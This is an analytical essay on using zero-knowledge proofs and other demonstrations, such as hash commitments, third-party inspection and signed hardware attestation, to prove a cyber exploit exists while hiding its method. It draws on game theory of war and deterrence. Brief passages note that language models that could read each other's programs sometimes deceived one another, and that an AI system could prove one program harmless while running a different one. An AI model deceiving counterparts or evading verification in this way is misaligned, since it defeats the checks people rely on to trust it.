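The rival doesn't need to find the flaw if it can keep the attacker from reaching it. When the PHP patches came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix immediately, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). French public bodies and the University of Vienna were among those that had shut down their websites after the leak, before the patches came out. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution during the updates.

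A grid operator could likewise cut the links between its control system and the outside world and send engineers to work the breakers by hand. It could do this without knowing the flaw, because the statement names the program. Running the grid this way is expensive, and nobody would want to do it for years. The holder would lose its threat but might accept that, since its rival would be paying for extra staff and slower repairs without any attack.

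An easier response is to change the program slightly. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that an attacker who wants to take over a PHP server has to know its exact version and build, and many administrators reacted by configuring their servers to stop reporting the version number. The rival could go further and recompile its control software so that everything sits at different addresses. An exploit proof for a compiled program covers only those exact bytes. The flaw would still be there, and a skilled holder might adapt its exploit, but it would have to learn the new layout first.

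Replacing the software altogether takes longer. At the time of the leak, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported, and the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz expected that many copies built into other products would never get the patch. Industrial equipment is often older still. A replacement can also have its own flaws. Within two days of releasing the PHP patches, the project announced a related flaw that affected fully patched versions.

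### Striking first

The rival's most dangerous response is to attack before the holder does. Schelling analysed this temptation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

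Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were attacked first, 60 if it attacked first, and nothing if there were peace. It should wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 60%, and its estimate starts at 30%. It receives the proof, begins to search for the flaw, and realizes that the holder must know about the search. A holder that expects to lose its exploit soon has a reason to use it now, so the rival raises its estimate to 50% and puts its forces on alert. The holder sees the alert and prepares as well. The rival sees the preparations, its estimate passes 60%, and it attacks, although both sides would have preferred peace.

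The burglar can stop the householder from firing by shooting first. An exploit is harder to disarm, because it may be a file of a few hundred bytes with copies in ten cities. The rival could instead attack the holder's route to the grid, such as the hijacked machines that would send the exploit, or use its own perishable weapons while they still work. If striking first reduced the damage only from 100 to 95, the rival would do best to wait until it was 95% sure of an attack. The rival has a much stronger reason to strike first if the exploit depends on one stolen password or one agent in a substation.

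An exploit's short life puts pressure on its holder, even when the holder is a criminal. IT Brief New Zealand (2026) observes that keeping an exploit becomes riskier when somebody else may find the same flaw, which pushes attackers to act sooner. It cites the Zero Day Clock project, which measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first known attack. The average fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025, and by July 2026 it was minus 8 hours, meaning attacks now tend to begin before disclosure.

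States have more to lose than criminals. Wasting an exploit does a state much less harm than starting a war, so a state that expects peace should accept the loss. The danger arises in a crisis, when the holder already thinks that war is likely. On the figures above, the exploit has an 86% chance of still working in a month if the holder has kept quiet, and a 21% chance if it has published a proof. A holder that has published and expects fighting to start in a month may therefore decide to attack now, while the exploit still works.

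### Who else sees the proof

Cuéllar and colleagues built Cheesecloth to help researchers warn the public about software flaws. A software maker can ignore a private report, but a public proof would alert users without giving criminals the exploit. A state that wants to keep the flaw open would want to avoid alerting them.

If the proof is transferable, the rival can forward it to the company that wrote the program, to the program's other users and to its own allies, who can all check it. Many will then join the search for the flaw, including human experts who have no stake in the dispute and just want the software repaired. If the holder and the rival are both AI systems, the engineers who run the grid can check the proof too. A public repair could also expose the holder to attack by anyone if it uses the same program at home and is slow to update, because AI can turn a patch into a working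 exploit in 30 minutes.

An interactive proof, such as Cheesecloth's, limits the rival's ability to convince others, because its record convinces only the verifier who took part. This holds only if the protocol is zero-knowledge against dishonest verifiers as well as honest ones. In Schnorr's protocol, the rival could cheat by using a hash of the prover's first message as its challenge. The record would then be a hashed proof of the kind Fiat and Shamir invented, which anyone could check. No protocol stops the rival from relaying messages between the prover and someone else, such as the software company, and letting them choose the challenges. The company would then be as convinced as the rival.

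In 1996 the cryptographers Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced the designated-verifier proof, which convinces only one party even when it is a file. The holder proves that either its claim is true or it knows the rival's private key. The rival knows it has kept its key secret, so it concludes that the claim is true. Anyone else who sees the file can't rule out that the rival made it with its own key.

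We can build one with the toy numbers from the Schnorr example. The holder's secret is still 7, the exponent for which 2⁷ = 13 modulo 23. The rival's private key is 3, and its public key is 2³ = 8.

1. The holder does not know the rival's exponent, so it fakes that half, as a cheat would. It picks the challenge 4 and the answer 6 and works back to t = 9. The check holds because 2⁶ and 9·8⁴ are both 18.
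2. For its own half, it picks r = 2 at random and calculates t = 2² = 4.
3. It hashes both values of t together with the statement. Say the result is 9. The two challenges have to add up to 9, and one of them is already 4, so the other must be 5.
4. It answers with 2 + 5·7 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11. This check holds too, because 2⁴ and 4·13⁵ are both 16.

A prover can choose one of the two challenges in advance but not both, so with realistic numbers it has to know at least one of the exponents. Both halves pass, so an outsider cannot tell which one is fake. The rival could have made an equally good file by faking the half about 13. For a deterrent, the holder would replace the half about 13 with a statement about an exploit.

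The rival could cheat by publishing a key derived from, say, the text of a newspaper, so that nobody knows the matching private key. Only someone with the holder's secret could then have made the file, so anyone could rely on it as proof. The holder should therefore first make the rival prove that it knows its own private key.

These methods limit what the rival can prove to others, but they don't stop it from telling them. A government can pay a company to search its control software. The company may be sceptical, as PHP's maintainers were, but its customer would have told it which program to search.

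## Would a proven capability deter a rational rival?

Suppose the rival accepts the proof that the holder can switch off its power grid. Whether it then holds back depends on why it would have fought.

War destroys things, so two rational enemies should do better by agreeing at once to the outcome the war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays $20. With even chances, a war is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30, yet states do fight.

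Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. One is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve, and reasons to misstate it. If both are certain they would win, a war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Honest talk would solve this, but a state can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and sometimes it can win more easily by hiding it. The other explanation is that the two sides may see a deal they both like but not trust each other to keep it. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later reply, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance determines which of the disputes that meet them end in war.

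### What a proof can settle

A zero-knowledge proof addresses the part of the problem that comes from private information about means. Fearon's main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. He knew more than the Russians did, because Japan had better spies and had spent a decade reforming its army. But the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

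The Japanese faced the same dilemma as the holder of a power-grid exploit. A zero-knowledge proof would not have helped them, because nobody can express the quality of an army in equations. Such proofs are much better suited to a software flaw or a codebreaking method.

Fearon shows in a simple model that announcements have no effect if making them involves no sacrifice or risk. If a tough statement won concessions, every state would make it, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. A signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice or risk that a weaker state would not want to accept. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances or stationing soldiers abroad, and leaders do so by staking their reputations at home. Some of these signals work only because they create a risk of war.

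A zero-knowledge proof separates strong states from weak ones because a weak state, however willing it might be to send a proof, can't construct one without a witness (the secret information that the proof is based on). A state that holds an exploit can therefore show that it exists without mobilizing an army or pushing a crisis to the brink, which is a real gain.

It is less clear how often this would prevent a war. Fearon reasons that if private information about military strength were often decisive, leaders in a crisis would sometimes conclude from an enemy's stubbornness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this. Leaders revise their view of an enemy's willingness to fight all the time, and they might also have revised their view of its strength if they had seen evidence they could check. A cyber weapon is also almost entirely private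 information, whereas an enemy can estimate the size of an army.

### Resolve and promises

On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, but they doubted that Russia would use it over Serbia. Proof of the army's capability could not have removed that doubt.

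A zero-knowledge proof cannot show that a government is willing to use a capability, because a computer cannot check today what a government will do next month. The rival has more reason to doubt that willingness when the capability is an exploit, since using it will probably lead the rival to find and repair the flaw. The rival may accept that the holder can open the circuit breakers and still expect the holder to save its only exploit for a more important dispute.

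The rival also has to believe that it will be safe if it complies. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the refusal led to the Winter War. A rival facing a proven exploit is in a similar position, and a better proof makes it more certain that the exploit will still work after it complies and that the holder can make another demand.

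Some promises fail even when neither side has secrets. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and both value each year's share 10% less than the previous year's. One is rising, and would have a 40% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance from next year on. A war would cost the declining state 1.

- **If the declining state fights now,** it has a 60% chance of a prize worth 10 in total, so it expects 6 − 1 = 5.
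- **If it waits,** the most it can receive this year is 1. From next year the rising state will leave it just enough to make fighting pointless, which is 0.1 a year. In total it gets 1.9.

In a commitment problem, the declining state attacks because the rising state cannot bind itself to be generous later, even though a fair division would have suited both sides better. This kind of war requires both sides to know how power is shifting. A state that published a higher proved score for its AI models every month would give its rival that knowledge. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

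Fearon is more sceptical about the temptation to strike first as a cause of war, though a short-lived exploit could increase that temptation. He accepts that a large enough advantage for the attacker would make every peaceful deal unstable, but doubts that leaders reason this way even in a crisis like July 1914. He thinks the advantage mostly leaves less room for a deal, which aggravates other causes of war. He also cites Robert Powell, who argued that Schelling's spiral of mutual fear does not arise between rational enemies.

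### When silence gives a party away

Once proofs are available, a party that does not offer one also reveals something. Economists call the result unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic paper on it in 1981. In Grossman's paper, buyers assume that a product is bad if the seller could easily prove that it is good but does not.

Suppose a secret capability has strength 2, 6 or 10. The holder knows its strength, but the rival knows only that the three values are equally likely. The rival concedes an amount equal to the strength it expects. If no holder can prove its capability's strength, the rival expects the average, 6, and concedes 6 to every holder.

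Now suppose proofs are free. A holder of strength 10 proves it and gets 10. The rival can then infer that a silent holder has strength 2 or 6, so it concedes only 4 to a silent holder. That makes a holder of strength 6 prove its strength too, which leaves only a holder of strength 2 silent. The rival therefore learns the weakest holder's strength even though that holder proves nothing. A holder that proves only that its strength is "at least 6" gets 6, because the rival infers that it could not prove 10.

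If giving a proof lowers a holder's payoff by 3, a holder of strength 10 still prefers to give one, because it gets 7 instead of the 6 it would get by staying silent with the others. The silent holders then get 4 each. A holder of strength 6 would get only 3 by giving a proof, so only the strongest holder gives one. But this depends partly on what the rival expects. If the rival already takes silence to mean a strength of 2, the holder of strength 6 also prefers to give a proof and get 3, which makes the rival's belief about silence correct.

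If proving lowers a holder's payoff by 5, all three can stay silent, since the strongest would get 5 by proving and 6 by staying silent. The table lists every stable pattern in which holders of equal strength behave alike.

| Cost of a proof | Who proves | What a silent holder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 10 and 6 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 10 alone, or 10 and 6 | 4, or 2 |
| 4 to 6 | Nobody, or 10 alone | 6, or 4 |
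| Over 6 | Nobody | 6 |

The ability to prove can harm everyone who has it. When proving lowers a holder's payoff by 5 and the rival expects the strongest holder to prove, staying silent brings only 4. The strongest therefore proves and is left with 5, while the other two get 4 each. All three would have had 6 if proving were impossible. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) also finds, in a much more general model, that a party that can disclose hard evidence is sometimes worse off than if it could not.

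The main drawback of proving that a secret weapon works is the information the proof leaks, since computing time is cheap. In the earlier illustrative figures for a well-equipped rival, publishing a proof cut an exploit's chance of surviving 30 days from 86% to 21%. If the rival's concessions shrink in the same proportion, a holder of strength 10 gets about 2.4 by publishing a proof and would do much better by staying silent. Leakage therefore restores the option to hide, which easy proofs would otherwise remove. Unraveling should be strongest for capabilities that keep their value once rivals know about them, such as an AI model's general skill at mathematics. A lab that could easily prove its model's score but stayed silent would appear to have a poor one.

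Silence is also safer when the rival knows that some holders can't offer a proof. A holder might depend on a hardware attack that no circuit describes, or on an agent inside a substation. Suppose half the holders at each strength can't offer a proof, and proofs are free for the rest. Every holder of strength 6 or 10 that can prove it does so. The silent group then contains all the holders of strength 2 and half of the others, with an average strength of 5. The rival therefore treats the weakest holder as having a strength of 5 instead of 2, because it can't distinguish that holder from a strong one that can't prove its strength. As zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) make more kinds of claim provable, being unable to offer a proof becomes a less believable reason for silence.

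In these examples the rival concedes a little more for each extra unit of strength, but deterrence is often all or nothing. If the rival attacks only when it expects a strength below 5, silence protects every holder because it leads the rival to expect 6. The strongest holder then has no reason to start the unraveling. But if the rival comes to expect proofs and treats their absence as a sign of weakness, the holders of strength 6 and 10 will have to provide them, and the rival will attack the holder of strength 2.

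### How states treat their secret weapons

In *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (2013), written for the Pentagon, RAND Corporation researcher Martin Libicki explores how a state could demonstrate that it can carry out a cyberattack. Brandishing would have to declare a capability, suggest that its owner might use it in a particular circumstance, and indicate that using it would really hurt. According to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for changing could revealing cyber capabilities prevent cyber war* (2013), the report says the most obvious method is to break into the enemy's system, leave a calling card and hope that somebody passes it on to the country's leaders.

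A zero-knowledge proof could replace the calling card by letting the holder declare the capability without an intrusion that the defenders could investigate. It could help show that an attack would do damage, if the proven statement is that the exploit opens the breakers. It could not show when the holder would use the exploit. Somebody would still have to pass the proof on to the country's leaders, who could not check it and would have to trust their own cryptographers.

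Libicki also considers a use of brandishing that needs no conditional threat. As Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* summarizes, a state can undermine a rival's trust in the rival's own data just by suggesting that an attack has already corrupted it. A proof would spoil this effect, because an exact statement about one database would give the rival less reason to worry about the rest.

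Reputation can partly replace a demonstration. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, writes that as long as other countries know what the United States can do in cyberspace, the threat of a cyber reprisal is inevitably part of its deterrent. In the example, the rival already expects a famous holder to have a high number, even if it stays silent. A proof is worth more to a newcomer that nobody expects to have a strong capability, such as a small state or a recently built AI system.

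Gartzke and Lindsay are generally sceptical of cyberwar and think that cyber operations mainly add to the power of states that are already strong. On that view, a proven exploit would do little for a holder with nothing else to back it up. But they see one serious danger, which is the use of secret cyber operations against a rival's nuclear command system. Nuclear powers can display their missiles, and this helps keep the peace because everyone can judge the balance. If a state secretly learns to block its rival's launch orders, the balance changes without the rival knowing it, and the rival goes on making threats that it can no longer carry out.

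Fearon's $100 example shows how this leads to war. Suppose the rival believes it would win with probability 60%, so it will not accept less than $40. The state that has sabotaged the launch system knows that its own chance is really 90%, so it will not accept less than $70. Together they want at least $110, which is more than there is to divide. If the rival learned the truth, it would put its own chance at 10%, a war would be worth −$10 to it, and it would accept almost any terms. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that a state that learns of such an attack might compromise instead of escalating. A believable proof would therefore help if the sabotage still worked after it was announced.

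Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that a proven capability could deter a rational rival. Their historical example is CANOPY WING, a secret American programme described in documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The attackers would get only one chance, because the enemy would eventually rebuild its communications and make much of their intelligence useless. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such capabilities are "best used rather than threatened". A zero-knowledge proof would hide the technique, but the Soviets would only have needed to hear that somebody could imitate their commanders to start changing their procedures.

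Green and Long think this literature is too pessimistic, because states in a long peacetime rivalry have reasons to signal secret capabilities that are replaceable or hard to counter. A zero-knowledge proof should slightly widen the range of capabilities worth signalling, because a rival that does not know the method finds it harder to prepare a defence.

Their own submarine case suggests that this may be worth little. In the 1960s the American navy could quite easily have proved its tracking ability by sending Moscow the positions of several Soviet submarines, without saying how it had found them. The Soviets could have checked the positions against their own records. They would then have known that their boats were too noisy or too predictable, which would probably have told their engineers what to work on. American leaders feared this response, and the Soviets did respond this way once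 they learned the secret.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats disclosure as a choice of what to reveal, how and when, and draws on American cases such as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. A zero-knowledge proof gives the holder finer control over what it reveals, because the holder can fix the exact statement in advance. The holder loses control over timing once it publishes the proof, because nobody can withdraw it.

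### Disclosure on conditions

Unlike the states in Fearon's model, computer programs might be able to bind themselves. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023) build on an idea called program equilibrium to examine what rational agents could achieve if they could read one another's commitments.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players must instead submit programs that can read each other's source code, one player can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays any other program. The other player then gets cooperation only by submitting the same program.

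DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Each player chooses a device, a rule fixed in advance that determines, based on the other players' devices, what the player does and to whom the player discloses its private information. A player may stay silent but cannot disclose anything false.

Their main example is a dispute over territory worth 1. In a war, each country would lose 0.1, whichever won. Country 2's army is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. Country 1 considers both equally likely and makes a single offer.

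- **A generous offer of 0.6** satisfies even a strong country 2, which expects 0.7 − 0.1 from a war. Country 1 keeps 0.4.
- **A stingy offer of 0.2** satisfies only a weak country 2. Half the time country 1 keeps 0.8, and half the time it fights a strong army and expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The average is 0.5.

Country 1 makes the stingy offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would not risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. Once it knew the place, it would raise its offer to 0.6 but also attack the weak point. If the attack took 0.3 from country 2, it would be left with 0.3. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights for an expected 0.6.

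Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2's device lets the inspectors in only if country 1's device commits to offering 0.7 to a strong country 2 and to not exploiting the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.3 rather than the 0.2 it would get from a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove what game theorists call a folk theorem. Suitable devices can stabilize any outcome that the players could bring about together, provided each player expects at least as much from it as it could secure if the others punished it while withholding their secrets. Each device discloses its owner's secrets and plays its agreed part if all the others are the agreed devices. If one player submits a different device, the rest share their information with each other, keep it from that player and carry out the punishment. The result covers outcomes in which no one wastes resources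 on war, including some that would collapse if players could lie about their strength.

Devices that accept only exact copies of one another are fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that judges others by what they would do. It runs their programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but its expected gain is at most

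ū · (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where ū is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. If ε is 1%, the cheat can gain about 2% of that.

The framework assumes that players can verify disclosures, can see one another's commitment devices, cannot escape their own, and share a source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are this transparent, and they present the framework as an ideal. They still expect it to matter more for AI, because computer systems could become much better than people at showing how they work and at making complicated conditional commitments.

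They also list obstacles specific to AI. A system that reveals its source code has to demonstrate that this code governs its behaviour. The code may contain secrets that the system wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. Systems from different developers may not understand each other's commitments. One suggested remedy is to put copies of both systems in a sealed box, where they can fully inspect each other. The copies report only what the two systems have agreed to release, and the box erases its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

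Later papers raise these concerns too. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived. It also cites a theoretical result that the ability to simulate an opponent can make new threats possible.

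### Could a zero-knowledge proof take the inspectors' place?

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, considers the case where country 2 can prove its strength without exposing its weak point. The conditional devices are then unnecessary. A strong country 2 proves its strength, country 1 offers 0.6, and there is no war. A zero-knowledge proof is meant to provide this kind of partial disclosure, with the exploit's method corresponding to the weak point.

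But country 2 gets 0.6 after its proof, the same as it would have expected from the war. Country 1 names the terms, so it keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. If the proof leaks anything at all, country 2 does better by fighting. Country 2 has a good reason to offer a proof only if it can name the terms itself or if country 1 commits in advance to giving it more than 0.6. That commitment would again require a binding promise.

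Strength is also harder to separate from the secret in practice than in the model. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that partial disclosure is enough only if the disclosing party has nothing to gain by lying about what it still hides. Country 2 meets this condition because a fair division of the territory does not depend on where its weak point is. But an exploit's value depends on its method. A flaw that the rival could repair in ten days is worth much less than one in hardware that would take years to replace, so a holder that keeps the method secret will want the rival to believe the flaw is in hardware. The proof shows that the exploit works, but the two sides can still disagree about how long it will last, and the holder still has Fearon's incentive to exaggerate.

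Country 2 can prove that certain bytes open a circuit breaker, but not that it would win a war with probability 70%. Even if both countries are honest, they may disagree about how opening the breaker would affect their chances.

Zero-knowledge proofs might be more useful for the devices themselves. An AI system could commit to its program and prove that the program never attacks a rival that complies, without revealing the rest of the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton's other obstacle would remain, because the system could prove that one program is harmless and then run a different one.

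## What other ways are there to show a capability and keep the method?

A rival must trust mathematics and software to accept a zero-knowledge proof. The holder can also demonstrate its capability in other ways, which differ in what they prove, what they reveal and whom the rival has to trust.

| Method | What it proves | What it gives away | Whom the rival has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash now and open it later | The holder had a certain file by a certain date | Nothing at first, everything once opened | Nobody |
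| Let a third party inspect the secret | Whatever the third party is willing to confirm | The secret, to the third party | The third party |
| Run a test on a chip that signs its results | A certain program gave a certain output | The program and its output | The chip's maker and its owner |
| Compare an object with a reference object | The two objects match | Almost nothing, if they do match | Nobody, if its own inspectors attend |
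| Attack an agreed harmless target | The holder can defeat that target | The technique it used | Nobody |

### Hashes of unpatched flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes very few of these flaws, because more than 99% had no patch yet. For some of the others, the team published 15 hashes, each the fingerprint of a report or a working exploit. Two were for attacks on web browsers and one was for a way past a phone's lock screen. The team promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could hash it and compare the result with the hash published in April.

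If the hashes match when the document is released, the commitment proves that Anthropic had the document in April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash what the document contains, and according to a footnote in the post, the files "could be empty". A rival therefore has no reason to fear a hash until the holder reveals the document, and then the rival can repair the flaw.

In July the post still showed all 15 as bare hashes, and Anthropic does not appear to have revealed what was hashed since then. It has disclosed flaws that fit some of the descriptions. For example, one hash was for a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart and is written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. Anthropic later disclosed a flaw in Firecracker, a program of that kind, but through a separate ledger that uses a different hash function, so the disclosure does not let anyone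 check the April hash.

That ledger is much larger. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, 629 of those flaws had been patched, and the ledger held 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Once the maintainers have the report, the entry also shows the flaw's severity, but the project's name stays hidden until the disclosure period ends.

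A dishonest holder could publish a thousand hashes of guesses and open only the correct ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can at least count how many it has not opened. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A hash is therefore evidence only from the day someone outside the company saw it.

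Outsiders also have to check that Anthropic opens its findings. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity counted 27 opened findings and ten still closed after the company's 90-day deadline (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). By November the page listed more than 90 published vulnerability records. Garrity also noticed that some patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, possibly because someone else had found the same flaws first.

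Two rivals could make hashes more useful by opening a random sample. Suppose the holder publishes the hashes of 20 exploits for the rival's software, and the rival picks ten at random for the holder to open. If five of the 20 were fake, the chance of picking ten genuine ones would be only 1.6%. A rival that sees ten working exploits can therefore be fairly sure that at least six of the other ten work too. It doesn't learn which programs those other exploits attack, though it would from an exploit proof. The holder gives up half its arsenal, so this doesn't help a state with one good secret.

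A careless commitment can leak its contents. On 29 November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted the hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper and said he had been briefed on it. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning. Anyone can hash likely titles until one matches, even though nobody can run a good hash function backwards. At a billion guesses a second, a computer can try a trillion titles in 17 minutes. Hoskinson had not mixed a long random number into the title before hashing it, which would have made guessing hopeless. An exploit only a few bytes long would also need a random number, because it is short enough to guess.

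### The announcement of December 2026

Hoskinson's post came midway through a week of rumours. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that AI labs were almost certainly withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Over the weekend people claimed online that Anthropic had broken 2048-bit RSA. Metz describes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* how nearly two dozen cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to help the world deal with a real break. Anthropic's share price rose 15%. If the rumours caused the rise, investors were paying for a capability that the company had not shown or even claimed to have.

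The papers Anthropic published on 30 November described how a quantum computer could attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, not RSA. The attack works only with keys far larger than anyone uses. Because the method was public, outsiders could quickly judge how dangerous it was. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the review group, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no real threat to the standards.

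Two days later, the National Security Agency issued a warning that outsiders could not check. It said that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the agency and two other American cyber offices saw no immediate and widespread threat yet. The agencies urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported them.

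On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, but he gave no details, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He saw no need to bring forward Britain's deadlines of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, though he encouraged organizations to move sooner if they could.

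Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticized the vague warnings and demanded to know which algorithms were affected. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and came closest to answering. Gongora's *Digital security* quotes his advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Anyone trying to rediscover the method could use these remarks and decisions as clues.

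OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the papers of 30 November and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly informed the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, but they planned to move their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027. After the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to suspend such research, the companies replied that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

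### What a proof would have added

The public did not know which algorithms were weak or how much an attack would cost. A zero-knowledge proof of these facts would have revealed them, because they are part of the statement being proved. The labs and the government chose to withhold the statement as well as the method. If they had named an algorithm and a cost, most companies would probably have acted on their word alone.

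A proof would have mattered more to people who distrust American labs and codebreaking agencies. The kind of proof the labs could have given depends on the weakness. If the attack works on real keys, they could have decrypted messages or factored numbers that doubters chose. If it is practical only for smaller keys, they could have run the same test on those, but doubters would have had to estimate how the required computation grows with key size.

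If the attack exists only on paper, the labs would need to prove a theorem about its running time. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) describes a system for showing that somebody has a proof in Lean without revealing the proof. But cryptanalysts often estimate an attack's speed using assumptions they cannot prove, even for the number field sieve, the method behind the factoring records, so there may be no theorem to prove. The labs would also need to avoid Groth16 and other systems that depend on elliptic curves, since doubters might suspect that the labs could forge those proofs.

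Third parties can judge matters that no equation covers. Whitehouse could say that Britain's timetable was still good enough, and an expert who inspected an exploit for a power grid could estimate how many weeks repairs would take. An exploit proof doesn't provide this kind of judgment, which is a serious gap for a deterrent.

But the third party usually has to see the secret to judge it, and may then use it or leak it. Hoskinson's post shows how a person can give something away without meaning to. Both sides also have to accept the third party, so two rivals who can't agree on one cannot use this method. The National Security Agency could not play that role between an American lab and China, and Britain's NCSC has a similar problem because it belongs to an American ally. Independent academics, such as those in the review group, might do better if both governments trusted them and let them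 examine classified work.

### A chip that signs what it ran

Hardware attestation is meant to replace the human referee with a chip. The manufacturer puts a private signing key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. The chip then runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program, signs the hash together with the output, and releases both.

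For the power-grid exploit, the rival would write a program that simulates its control software and outputs "yes" if the secret input opens the circuit breaker. The holder would run the program on its own chip and send back the signed "yes". The rival would learn as much as from a zkVM proof, but the chip would run at close to normal speed, so it could handle a simulated network of many machines or an AI model that works on a problem for days. Neither is practical yet with proof systems.

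The guarantee lasts only as long as the signing key stays secret. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted these keys from Intel chips in *Foreshadow* (2018), using software that exploited the way the processor guesses ahead. Intel repaired that flaw. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The same value stored at the same address always looked the same when encrypted, and the researchers used these patterns to recover the signing keys of fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign any result for any program, including a "yes" from a test that never took place.

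Chip makers generally do not promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to the machine. A customer who rents a server from a large cloud company can accept this risk, because the company has a reputation to lose and little reason to tamper with its own hardware. In a contest between states, the chip's owner is the party making the threat, and it has a strong motive to tamper and a large budget for it. Moving the chip to the rival's laboratory would not solve the problem, because the rival could then open the chip and take the exploit.

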